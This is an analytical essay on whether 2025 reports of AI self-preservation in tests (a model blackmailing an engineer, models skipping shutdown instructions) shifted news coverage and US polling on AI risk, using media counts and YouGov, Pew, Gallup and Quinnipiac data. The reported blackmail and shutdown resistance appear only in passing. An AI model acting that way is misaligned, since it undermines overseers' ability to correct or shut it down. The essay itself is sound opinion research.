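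Sanchis also comes closest to a monthly series on news coverage of AI risk. A chart in the follow-up plots 16 narratives about AI from January 2025 to June 2026, including "AI is out of control" and "AI as an existential threat". If the self-preservation reports changed how journalists wrote about AI, the change should appear in "AI is out of control". But the chart has no printed values and its scale runs up to 800 articles, so an increase of ten or twenty in May 2025 would be hard to see. It would be worth asking CARMA for the underlying numbers.

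Sanchis writes that the loss of human oversight was the leading AI risk in 2025 coverage. The accompanying chart doesn't show whether the blackmail story contributed to this, because it begins in the second half of 2025, after the first two reports, and includes no earlier coverage for comparison. The category is also much wider than self-preservation, and would include an article about a welfare office that lets software reject claims without any human check.

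For comparison, Anthropic's share of company coverage rose from 4% in 2025 to 17% in the first half of 2026. Sanchis attributes the increase to the company's disputes with the US government over export controls and military uses of AI. CARMA's method can therefore detect a large change in attention to Anthropic, at least when the news continues for months.

### The OECD's count of incidents

In mid-2025 the OECD's monitor was adding about 330 incident reports a month, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The OECD gives two daily averages in a single document, around 10 in one passage and 30 in another. The monthly figure works out to about 11 a day, which is close to the lower average.

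The growth in this count since 2022, often cited as a sign that AI is causing more harm, may come partly from a change in method. In November 2024 the OECD switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models, and it has been reclassifying earlier events to match. Until it finishes, comparisons between counts from before and after the switch will mix two methods.

The growth also has little to do with models resisting shutdown. Reports of malicious actors using AI, mainly for scams and disinformation, have increased most, to eight times their 2022 level, according to TIME. Since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

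The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is growing, intermittent or shrinking. Its summary highlights synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. These themes cover harms that people do with AI or suffer from it, not signs of a model protecting itself. A monthly average of all entries does not isolate coverage of the self-preservation reports. A more detailed monthly breakdown would still not show how many articles they generated, because the monitor counts events.

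### Which AI risks the press usually covers

Allaham and colleagues provide a baseline for judging how unusual the blackmail story was. They studied news articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published from January 2022 to October 2024. The study ends seven months before the first report, so it cannot show any effect of that report.

Of the 178,172 links on their filtered list, they managed to download 31,252 articles. Paywalls and dead links blocked the rest, which tilts the sample towards free news sites. GPT-4o then picked out the articles that described some negative impact of AI, 12,385 in all, and assigned each impact to one of seven risk categories. An article could fall into several. The US figures for the five leading categories were:

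| Risk category | Share of US articles |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% |

Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6% of South African articles but 25.1% of Israeli ones. Misuse was the most common category in Britain and Australia.

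The blackmail and shutdown tests belong under system safety, a category that made up a fifth of US articles but also includes chatbots that are simply unreliable. Allaham and colleagues found that left-leaning US outlets used the category for stories about systems with weak safeguards and poor abilities, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and the loss of control over civilisation. Stories about AI escaping human control were therefore only part of that fifth, and their share varied by outlet. Before 2025, a reader of AI risk news would have seen far more stories about lost jobs and scams than about AI disobeying people.

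The study would be fairly easy to repeat for April to July 2025. In a test sample of 300 impacts, GPT-4o perfectly matched the researchers' labels for system safety, though only a limited number of the impacts can have been in that category. A new version would need a narrower category that separates models acting against their operators from models making mistakes.

### Counting the blackmail story directly

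No one appears to have published a count of the blackmail or shutdown stories based on GDELT, Media Cloud (an archive of online news for researchers) or television transcripts. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, includes individual articles such as HuffPost's, but volunteers and editors choose what goes into it, so the number of articles it holds does not measure how much coverage there was.

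A researcher could make such a count by searching the full text of a fixed list of outlets for "blackmail" within a few sentences of "Anthropic", "Claude" or "AI model", and separately for "shutdown" near "OpenAI", "o3" or "Palisade". She could then compare daily totals from before 22 May with those from 23 May onwards, first counting every copy of a text and then counting each text only once. She could also count AI copyright stories in the same outlets for comparison. If those doubled as well, the outlets were probably just publishing more about AI that week.

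Television coverage has to be searched separately, through captions. Captions often garble names ("Claude" may appear as "cloud" or "Claud"), so a search for "blackmail" near "artificial intelligence" would be more reliable.

### Stories published and people reached

Even a perfect count would not measure how many people saw the story. If 300 small websites with 200 readers each reprinted an agency article, they would add 300 to the count but reach at most 60,000 people. An evening news programme with three million viewers would add one, or nothing if the researcher monitors only text.

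Adding up audiences overstates how many people a story reached, because it counts some of them more than once. If two newspapers have a million readers each and 600,000 people read both, together they reach 1.4 million people, not two million. Someone who follows AI news closely may have seen the blackmail story ten times, which counts as ten views but only one person reached.

No single source seems to give audience figures for the most-watched television and video items about the tests. Palisade's list of outlets that have featured its work contains no viewing figures. Television ratings usually cover a whole programme, so they include viewers who missed the AI item. Online videos have public view counts, but these keep growing for years, so a total from late 2026 would include people who first saw the video long after the summer of 2025. Sanchis tracks how often AI comes up on the 100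 leading podcasts, but counts episodes rather than listeners.

People who saw the story may have forgotten it by the next day, so surveys that ask who had heard of it measure awareness better than coverage does. Coverage is an even worse guide to how people feel. In Sanchis' figures, the share of emotional signals in AI coverage that expressed trust fell from 35% in 2025 to 26% in 2026. Over the same period, the share of the public who named trust as their strongest feeling about AI rose from 28% to 33%. The comparison is rough because CARMA's analysts identified the emotions in the articles, while the public figures come from answers to a survey question. Still, a researcher who had only the news data would have wrongly guessed that public trust had fallen.

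## Polls before and after: which measures of concern moved

Few pollsters asked the same question before and after the reports, which is necessary to find out whether people became more worried. Our World in Data, a research site that charts long-run trends, says comparable opinion data on AI is rare. YouGov, a polling company that surveys its own online panel, came closest. It asked Americans about human extinction in early March 2025, eleven weeks before the blackmail story, and again at the end of June, a few days after coverage of Anthropic's second study began.

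### Concern about the end of the human race

YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Seven waves from 2023 to the spring of 2026 gave these results:

| Field dates | Respondents | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
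| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The June 2025 poll put concern at 43%, the same level as in November 2023 and slightly below that of April 2023. YouGov got 46% in two separate polls that April, soon after more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a pause in AI development, and 43% in November (YouGov, 2023). By the end of 2024 the figure had dropped to 36%, according to Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. It was 37% in March 2025 (YouGov, 2025) before rising to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025).

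The 2023 figures are a fair but imperfect comparison. In the first April poll, the question came straight after one about the pause that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened people into saying they were concerned. For the second poll, YouGov moved the pause question later, asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, and skipped the concern question for the 10% who thought AI could not possibly end humanity. The total who said they were concerned was 46% in both polls.

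In the latest of the seven waves, from YouGov (2026), 45% were concerned. A scare of a few weeks would have faded by then, unless later news kept it alive. With nine months between the last two waves, concern could also have dipped and risen again unseen. (A September 2026 wave, in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, has 61% of liberals concerned, up from 42% in 2023, and conservatives almost unchanged.)

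### How much of the rise could be chance

The March and June polls are small, and weighting makes them effectively smaller. In March, the most heavily weighted respondent counted more than a hundred times as much as the least. The size of the resulting uncertainty depends on the standard error, the typical size of a chance error. For a change between two polls it is

standard error = √( D₁p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + D₂p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

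where p is the share in each poll, n the number of respondents and D the design effect.

1. Suppose first that both polls were simple random samples, so that D is 1. The standard error is then 2.1 points, and the six-point rise is 2.9 times as large. Chance would be a poor explanation.
2. YouGov's March file gives the standard deviation of the weights as 0.921. When weights average one, the design effect from weighting is roughly one plus the square of that number, here 1.85. The 1,132 respondents therefore carry about as much information as a simple random sample of 613. The same formula reproduces YouGov's published margin of 4 points.
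3. For June, YouGov's article gives a margin of "approximately 4%" and no details of the weights. The files for two polls that August, one by YouGov (2025) on what AI can do and one by YouGov (2025) on its effects, imply design effects of 1.79 and 1.72. Any value from 1.7 to 1.85 gives a standard error of about 2.8 points for the change.
4. The rise is then a little over 2.1 standard errors, and the 95% interval is 6 points plus or minus 5.5.

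The true rise could be as small as half a point or as large as 11.5 points. If nothing had changed, a gap of six points or more in either direction would still appear about 3% of the time. YouGov publishes whole percentages, so the unrounded rise could be from five to seven points, or 1.8 to 2.5 standard errors. The low end of that range is below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

The December 2024 wave gave 36%, so the low reading in March was probably not a fluke. If the December poll had a similar design effect, the two earlier polls together average 36.5%, and the rise to June is 6.5 points plus or minus 4.8, or 2.7 standard errors. Concern about extinction probably grew between the winter and the end of June, but the size of the increase is far less certain.

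All these margins also depend on volunteers on an online panel, once weighted, answering like a random sample of the country. Nobody can check that from the file, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

The share of respondents who were "very concerned" rose from 14% to 16%, an increase of one standard error. Most of the increase came from people who had previously said "somewhat concerned".

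Researchers conventionally want an 80% chance of detecting a true change as statistically significant. A pair of polls like this has that chance only if the change is at least about 2.8 standard errors.

| Pair of polls | 95% margin on the change | Smallest change the pair would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, extinction, very or somewhat concerned, March to June 2025 | ±5.5 points | 8 points |
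| YouGov, extinction, very concerned, March to June 2025 | ±4 points | 6 points |
| Pew, all adults, August 2024 to June 2025 | ±2.3 points | 3 points |
| Pew, all adults, June 2025 to June 2026 | ±2.4 points | 3.5 points |
| Pew, adults under 30, August 2024 to June 2025 | ±5.9 points | 8.5 points |

(The Pew rows that start in August 2024 assume that the survey of that month was as precise as the one in June 2025.)

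A true rise of six points would have been statistically significant in YouGov's two polls only 57% of the time, and a true rise of three points only 19% of the time. Small effects that do reach significance will look too big. If the real rise was three points, the observed rise had to be at least five and a half points to be significant, nearly double the real rise. To detect a three-point change reliably, YouGov would have needed about 7,500 people in each poll.

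### Worries that the reports should not have affected

YouGov asked about fifteen possible effects of AI in March 2025 and again in spring 2026, and its June article gives new figures for four of them. Concern that people will meet face to face less often is a good comparison item, because a story about a model blackmailing an engineer gives people no reason to worry about that. The last column combines "very" and "somewhat" concerned.

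| Possible result of AI | Very concerned, March 2025 | Very concerned, June 2025 | Very concerned, April 2026 | Change in very or somewhat, March 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 58% | 63% | 63% | −4 |
| Erosion of privacy | 53% | – | 54% | −2 |
| Political propaganda | 52% | – | 56% | −3 |
| Replacement of human jobs | 48% | – | 45% | −1 |
| Manipulation of behaviour | 48% | – | 53% | 0 |
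| Decline of human oversight | 47% | – | 57% | +1 |
| Power of surveillance states | 46% | – | 52% | −1 |
| Dependency on technology | 45% | 50% | 49% | −3 |
| Less creativity and drive | 44% | 49% | 50% | 0 |
| Power of technology companies | 43% | – | 46% | 0 |
| Harmful weapons | 42% | – | 44% | +2 |
| Less face-to-face contact | 41% | 46% | 47% | +2 |
| Criminal activities | 40% | – | 39% | −3 |
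| Reinforcement of biases | 35% | – | 37% | +1 |
| Mental health problems | 33% | – | 43% | +7 |
| **End of the human race** | 14% | 16% | 18% | +8 |

The share of people "very concerned" about extinction rose by two points, while the share "very concerned" about each of the four comparison items rose by five. The six-point rise in extinction concern also includes people who were "somewhat" concerned, so it is not directly comparable with the five-point rises in the June column.

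That does not establish the opposite either, because the same increase in worry can produce different percentage-point changes at different starting levels. Few people were close to being very concerned about extinction, so even a real increase in worry would change few of their answers to "very concerned." One way to allow for this is to assume that people's levels of worry about each item follow a bell curve, and that people above a certain level answer "very concerned." Under these assumptions, all four comparison items moved by about 0.13 standard deviations between March and June.

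If concern about extinction had risen by the same amount, the share who were very or somewhat concerned would have gone from 37% to 42%, and the share who were very concerned from 14% to 17%. The actual June figures were 43% and 16%. By this estimate, a general rise in unease about AI accounts for nearly all of the change in concern about extinction.

The weak point in this comparison is that YouGov's article names only four of the fifteen worries, presumably because those four had risen the most. If the other eleven did not move, the average shift was only about 0.03 standard deviations, and extinction concern should have reached 38% instead of 43%. The full June figures would show how much the others moved. It is suggestive, though, that the article does not list the decline of human oversight among the increases, since that item is the closest to the subject of the reports.

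YouGov's questions about trust gave similar results. People influenced by the blackmail story should have less trust in AI to make ethical decisions, but the share with little or no such trust rose only from 65% in March to 67% in June. For unbiased decisions, it rose from 55% to 57%. Distrust in AI to provide accurate information rose more, from 43% to 50%, but this may simply be because people had encountered more chatbot mistakes.

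The share of employed Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. The share who worried about losing their own job or hours was 35%, almost unchanged since 2023.

### The trend before the reports

YouGov has also asked whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative. This question is less specific than the one about extinction, but YouGov asked it more often, including on 23–25 April (YouGov, 2025). Of all these series, this one has the shortest gap between polls before and after the reports, from April to June.

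| Date | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 34% | – |
| March 2025 | 40% | 29% |
| April 2025 | 41% | 36% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 26% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 32% |
| April 2026 | 46% | 31% |

Negative views had already risen by seven points before the blackmail reports. A straight line through the first three figures reaches about 45% by the end of June, only two points below the 47% recorded. But the earlier trend might not have continued, since negative views were no higher in August or the following April than in June. If they would have levelled off at 41% without the reports, some event in May or June could still account for the whole six-point rise.

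Positive answers fell by ten points between April and June, nearly four standard errors and the sharpest movement in the table. But they had risen by seven points in the seven weeks before that, so the drop from March to June was only three points, and they recovered by six points before the middle of August. These swings suggest that something besides opinion varies between waves, perhaps the questions people answer before this one.

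The same 1,112 people answered all of YouGov's June questions, so if that sample was a little gloomier than usual, concern about extinction, deepfakes and the effects on society would all have risen together. This possibility affects every YouGov comparison above. Comparison items cannot show whether the sample was unusually gloomy or the country had become gloomier, though neither would be a specific effect of the self-preservation reports.

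Between March 2025 and April 2026, the share who were very concerned about a decline of human oversight rose by ten percentage points, compared with an average of four across all fifteen worries. Mental health was the only other item to rise as much, which news of suicides after conversations with chatbots could explain. The rise in concern about oversight is about three standard errors, even after accounting for YouGov showing each person only ten of the fifteen items in 2026. If the blackmail story started this rise, the effect was slow to appear, and ten months of other AI news came between the story and the April 2026 poll.

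### Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel, with three possible answers. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) includes the full series.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
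| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose by fourteen points between 2022 and 2023, and no comparable rise followed in 2025. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports on 5,023 interviews from 9 to 15 June, two to three weeks after the blackmail and shutdown stories. The share was one point lower than in August 2024, plus or minus 2.3 points, so a rise of more than about a point is unlikely. The two-point rise over the next year is also within the margin of error.

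Behind the flat total, however, groups moved in opposite directions. The figures by age are in Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026):

| Age | August 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 59% | 56% | 59% |

The eight-point rise among adults under 30 in the year to June 2025 looks more like part of a steady climb than a jump after the May reports, because the same age group rose by another eight points in the year after the reports. The first rise is about 2.6 standard errors, but comparing four age groups makes it more likely that at least one will show a large change by chance.

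Combined figures can also hide opposite shifts within the two parties. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that between 2023 and June 2025, the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell from 59% to 50%, while the share of Democrats rose from 46% to 51%. The change of president during that period could have affected both.

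Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% answered "more harm" in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. YouGov's extinction series fell and recovered similarly, from 46% to 37% and back to 45%. Gallup's article does not give field dates. If the 2025 interviews finished before 23 May, the eight-point rise spans the reports and about a year of other news. If they took place later, the reports could explain the rise only through a delayed effect. As in Pew's data, adults under 30 changed most, from 36% to 47% in a year.

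Quinnipiac University released one poll before the reports, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 16 April 2025, and another after them, on 30 March 2026. In the second, 55% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) calls this an 11% increase, which presumably means 11 percentage points, from 44%.

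Quinnipiac's question about jobs serves as a comparison because a test in which a model skips its shutdown script is unrelated to employment. The share of adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% (Quinnipiac University, 2026), a bigger rise than the one in expected harm. The two polls are eleven months apart, and ten of those months came after the blackmail story.

YouGov, Gallup and Quinnipiac all found Americans more negative about AI in 2026 than in their previous year's polls. Of the three, only YouGov also polled in the summer in between, and most or all of the increase in its figures had already happened by then. This is the best evidence for a change around the time of the reports, but it comes from a single sample of 1,112 people.

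### Why the polls disagree

Concern about extinction rose by six points in YouGov's polling, while concern about AI in daily life did not change in Pew's. Both results can be accurate because the polls asked about different concerns.

The difference between fear of extinction and general unease about AI is clearest by age. In the second YouGov poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Pew's survey that year found the reverse pattern for general unease: 42% of the youngest group and 61% of the oldest were more concerned than excited. People who often used AI tools were also more worried about extinction than people who never did, by 63% to 37%. An older man who dislikes talking to a machine at the bank may be very uneasy about AI in daily life but dismiss the idea of extinction, while a student who uses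 ChatGPT every day may feel the opposite.

Pew's question can also miss increases in concern. Half the public had already chosen "more concerned than excited", and they would give the same answer if the blackmail story made them more worried. Someone who became both more worried and more excited could stay in the middle group. YouGov's four levels of concern can register at least some of these changes.

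Timing could account for some of the difference between the Pew and YouGov results. Pew's previous survey was in August 2024 and YouGov's was in March 2025. If concern fell over the winter and recovered by June, Pew would have missed both changes. Pew also finished its interviews eight days before Fortune's story on Anthropic's 16-model study, whereas YouGov started four days after it. It seems unlikely that this third report raised concern when the first two had not, but the polls cannot rule it out.

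The samples also differ, because Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly selected home addresses, while YouGov's members volunteer. Random selection is the better method, although after refusals at every stage, only about 3% of the people Pew first approached answer a given survey.

How much wording can matter is easiest to see in polls that ask about danger to humanity in other terms:

| What people were concerned about | Field dates | At least somewhat concerned |
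|---|---|---|
| AI causing the end of the human race | 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |
| AI dominating humans | 30 July–4 August 2025 | 69% |
| AI posing a threat to humanity | 4 December 2025 | 77% |
| A technology causing the end of the human race | 18 February–1 March 2026 | 41% |

The 69% comes from *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), a poll of 1,509 adults by the survey company Verasight. The other three figures come from YouGov. Differences in question wording account for most or all of the apparent 34-point rise in fear of AI across the first three figures, which span less than six months. A "threat to humanity" could mean mass unemployment, and YouGov's December question asked only whether AI "could" pose one.

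In the last row, YouGov found 41% concerned about technology ending the human race and, a month later, 45% concerned about AI doing so. This is logically odd, because AI is a technology, so nobody should be more concerned about AI than about technology in general. Chance could explain a gap of that size, but YouGov found a much larger one in April 2023, when 43% were concerned about human extinction from any cause and 66% about extinction by nuclear weapons. Naming a vivid cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned. Since the results depend partly on the wording, measuring change requires asking the same question again.

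A deeper objection is that the word "concerned" mixes how likely people think an event is with how bad they think it would be. Someone who gives extinction a one-in-a-thousand chance may be very concerned because the stakes are so high, while someone who thinks it quite likely, but thousands of years away, may not be concerned at all. The 2023 poll asked about both likelihood and concern. For AI, 44% called extinction at least somewhat likely and 46% were concerned, but for an "act of God" the figures were 62% and 42%.

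Almost everyone already knew that extinction would be bad, so if the Claude Opus 4 system card raised concern, it presumably did so by making loss of control seem more likely or by bringing it to mind. Asking people before and after the card's release how likely they thought loss of control was would have tested the first explanation more directly than YouGov's question about concern.

### Where AI ranks among people's problems

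Even if concern about AI rose substantially, people may still have given other problems priority. In June 2025, the month after the blackmail story, the Seismic Foundation surveyed people in five countries and found that AI ranked low among the problems they cared about. Seismic is a campaigning group, so it had no reason to make the issue look small. But a single survey can't show change over time, and AI may have ranked even lower in April, before the story.

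In mid-August 2025, YouGov asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Robots or AI ranked fifth at 16%, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). AI also ranked fifth in 2023, but that ranking used a different list and was based on how concerned people were about each threat.

Loss of control also competes with other worries about AI. Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 27% chose rogue AI as a concern while 64% chose job loss. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, more people were very concerned about a decline in human oversight (57%) than about job replacement (45%). These results don't necessarily conflict, because oversight can decline without any machine disobeying, as when a hospital chooses to let software decide which patients to see first.

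Kennedy and colleagues asked the 57% of adults who rated the risks of AI as high to explain why in their own words. The most common answer was the erosion of human skills and relationships (27%), followed by damage to accurate information (18%) and difficulty controlling AI (17%). That last group was roughly one in ten of all adults, three weeks after news stories about models that would not shut down. It includes people, such as a man in his sixties whom Pew quotes, who were thinking of slow regulators rather than models that don't follow instructions.

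By comparison, in an October 2025 poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo, 53% said they thought AI would destroy humanity (YouGov, 2025). People who believed this as firmly as they believe everyday facts would surely put AI at the top of any list of problems.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and included AI.

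## Separating the reports from other news of the same months

Sixteen weeks passed between YouGov's March and June 2025 polls, and the blackmail story was only one of the AI stories Americans could have read in that time. If another event raised concern, it should have changed answers to particular questions. For example, a warning about jobs should make people more worried about jobs.

### Other AI news between March and June 2025

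The reports competed with plenty of other news. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, filled its June newsletter with product launches and policy fights. It covered Claude Opus 4 as a strong coding model and mentioned the blackmail test only in the headline of a HuffPost article that quoted one of the centre's experts. The table lists the events most likely to have raised concern, with the change in the most relevant answers in YouGov's polls.

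| Date | Event | Answers it should have changed | YouGov's result by late June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | ChatGPT gains a realistic image generator | Deepfakes | Very concerned up 5 points |
| 3 April | *AI 2027*, a scenario that could end in human extinction | End of the human race | Concerned up 6 points |
| 20 May | Google unveils Veo 3, a video generator | Deepfakes | Very concerned up 5 points |
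| 22 May | House passes a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | Power of technology companies, human oversight | No increase reported |
| 28 May | Anthropic's chief executive warns of mass job losses | Jobs in one's industry, own job | Down 17 points since August 2024, and flat |
| 3 June | US AI Safety Institute drops "safety" from its name | Human oversight | No increase reported |
| 10 June | MIT study links essay-writing with ChatGPT to weaker brain activity | Dependency, creativity and drive | Very concerned up 5 points on both |
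| 16 June | OpenAI wins a $200 million Pentagon contract | Harmful weapons | No increase reported |
| 17 June | Amazon's chief executive says AI will shrink its office workforce | Jobs in one's industry, own job | As for 28 May |

Workers' views count against a simple explanation based on job fears, though the job warnings at first seem the strongest alternative to the reports. Five days after the blackmail story broke, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. But by June far fewer workers expected AI to cut jobs in their industry, and worry about losing one's own job had not risen.

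This evidence is inconclusive because the earlier figure on job cuts dates from August 2024. The share expecting cuts could have fallen to 25% by the spring and then risen to June's 31% after Amodei's interview. Workers can also feel safe in their own industry while fearing job cuts in others.

However, a second survey, the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker at USC* (2025), supports the same conclusion. Between November 2024 and July 2025, worries about AI replacing jobs eased slightly, while the share of people who saw AI's overall impact as negative rose from 22% to 28%. Most of the people who turned against AI probably did so for reasons other than job loss.

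AI-generated video fits the data better, since concern about deepfakes rose, as did distrust of AI to give accurate information. Veo 3 makes eight-second clips with dialogue and sound, and CSET noted that users had already shown it could produce fake news footage of election fraud and religious violence. The $249 price limited who could make such clips, but not who could watch them. The University of South Carolina team also links the more negative views in its survey to misinformation and to AI content that people cannot tell from human work.

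However, YouGov's comparison items, which have little to do with video, rose by the same five points. A general souring on AI is a simpler explanation than several stories each raising a different worry by the same amount.

The fight over state AI laws is the hardest news to separate from the reports. According to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), the House narrowly passed the budget bill containing a ban on such laws on 22 May, the day Anthropic released its system card, so comparing dates cannot separate the two. The Senate's 99–1 vote against the ban, which Bailey (2025) recounts, came on 1 July, a day after YouGov finished its interviews.

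*Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reports a poll of 763 voters on 18 June in which 55% opposed the ban, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. The poll does not show whether the fight over the ban made people more worried about AI, because there is no earlier poll to compare it with. The Institute for Family Studies, the think tank behind the poll, surveyed voters on the subject again in September and November (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*), too late to provide a baseline. YouGov reported no increase in June in the worries most closely related to the debate.

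*AI 2027* is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out because it deals with extinction, the fear that rose. YouGov polled three weeks after its publication and found general views of AI's effects almost unchanged, but did not report a new figure on extinction. The scenario probably reached a smaller audience than the blackmail story. But if it frightened people directly, the rise in extinction concern could have begun in April.

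### Designs that could isolate the reports

Matching events to survey answers makes an explanation more or less plausible, but it does not estimate how concerned people would have been without the reports. Social scientists have several research designs for estimating this, and each depends on a different assumption.

An interrupted time series is a formal way to extend an earlier trend past an event and treat the gap between the projected and actual figures as the event's effect. It assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else disturbed the figures at the same time. It also needs weekly or daily readings, and YouGov had only three readings on AI's effects on society before the reports.

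A panel avoids comparing different people by interviewing the same ones twice, but it assumes that neither other news nor the first interview changed their minds. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, describe a trade-off in timing the interviews. If they are close together, people may repeat their earlier answers to be consistent. If they are months apart, other news has more time to change people's views. The first interview can also prompt people to form an opinion on something they had barely considered, and few Americans probably had a settled view on AI blackmail in early May. Bertoli and colleagues propose a modified panel to reduce this problem, but a researcher would have had to start it before anyone knew the story was coming.

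It is much easier to ask people afterwards whether they heard the story and compare those who did with those who did not. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have held the same views, but people who take an interest in AI differ greatly from those who don't. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), a large survey from that summer, found that 22% of weekly AI users called AI a bad thing, compared with 55% of people who never used it in their personal lives.

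Suppose, using invented figures for exposure, that 60% of the weekly users and 20% of the non-users heard about the blackmail test, and that it changed nobody's mind. Of the people in these two groups who heard the story, 41% would call AI bad, compared with 51% of those who missed it. This difference could be misread as evidence that the story made people like AI more. For fear of extinction, the bias would probably run the other way, because frequent users were the more fearful group in YouGov's 2023 poll. Adjusting for AI use would help, but no questionnaire records everything that affects whether someone reads a story.

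### Surveys that an event interrupts

The most promising design relies on luck. Sometimes an event occurs while a survey is already under way, so that some respondents answer just before it and others just after. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2020), in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, describe how to use this accident. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

estimate = average answer after the event − average answer before it

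The accuracy of the estimate depends on two main assumptions, which Muñoz and colleagues call ignorability and excludability. Ignorability means that the day a person answers is unrelated to the views that person would hold. Excludability means that the date affects answers only through the event, so no other news, trend or season explains the difference.

An example from Muñoz and colleagues shows how ignorability can fail. The attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* on 7 January 2015 happened in the middle of a European survey. Satisfaction with the French government, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.88 points higher among people interviewed after the attack. But those people were also younger, more educated and harder to reach, and fewer of them had voted for the governing party. Muñoz and colleagues narrowed the comparison to 20 days on either side of the attack, which cut the sample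 from 1,867 to about 300, and reweighted the respondents so that the two groups matched. The estimate rose to 1.07.

Bertoli and colleagues divide the possible error into four parts:

error = differences between the groups + other changes over time + anticipation + changes in misreporting

Anticipation of the blackmail story should be close to zero, because hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew the result in advance. The groups could differ more than usual, because 23 May was the Friday before a holiday weekend in the United States, and the people who answer surveys on such a weekend may be unusual. Misreporting would change if a week of alarming headlines made "worried" seem the socially acceptable answer.

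The main difficulty is separating the effect of the reports from that of other changes over the same period. Muñoz and colleagues note that most studies of this kind concern events so prominent that minor news is unlikely to explain the result. The blackmail story was not that prominent. It broke three days after Veo 3's release and one day after the House vote, on a date Anthropic chose for a product launch that also brought favourable coverage.

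Many people interviewed after 23 May also never heard the story. If it had no effect on them, then:

average change = share who heard the story × average change among those who heard it

If a fifth of the public heard the story and became ten points more worried, the survey would show a rise of two points. Researchers call this an intent-to-treat effect. It understates the effect on people who heard the story, but it is the right figure for a question about the whole public. Of the 44 published studies that Muñoz and colleagues reviewed, only one explicitly limited its interpretation to the intent-to-treat effect.

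### Which surveys were in the field

Most surveys from these months, including the June polls by Pew Research Center (2025) and YouGov, did not coincide with any of the three reports. Surveys by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and by a centre at Elon University did not coincide with them either, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) and Imagining the Digital Future (2025).

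Anthropic published the third report on 20 June, while Verasight was collecting answers for *Americans are split on AI's growing role in society* (2025). The survey of more than 10,000 people behind the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) may also have been under way. Two other surveys, one by Civiqs and one by the sociologist Jones (2024), collected answers every day throughout the period. Jones's survey appears in *Support for AI Development*, a preprint updated in June 2026.

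| Survey | Interviews in 2025 | Reports that appeared during interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Civiqs | 26 April to 27 August, about 89 a day | All three |
| Jones | Every day, 11 a day | All three |
| Verasight | 19 to 24 June, 1,500 in all | Third |
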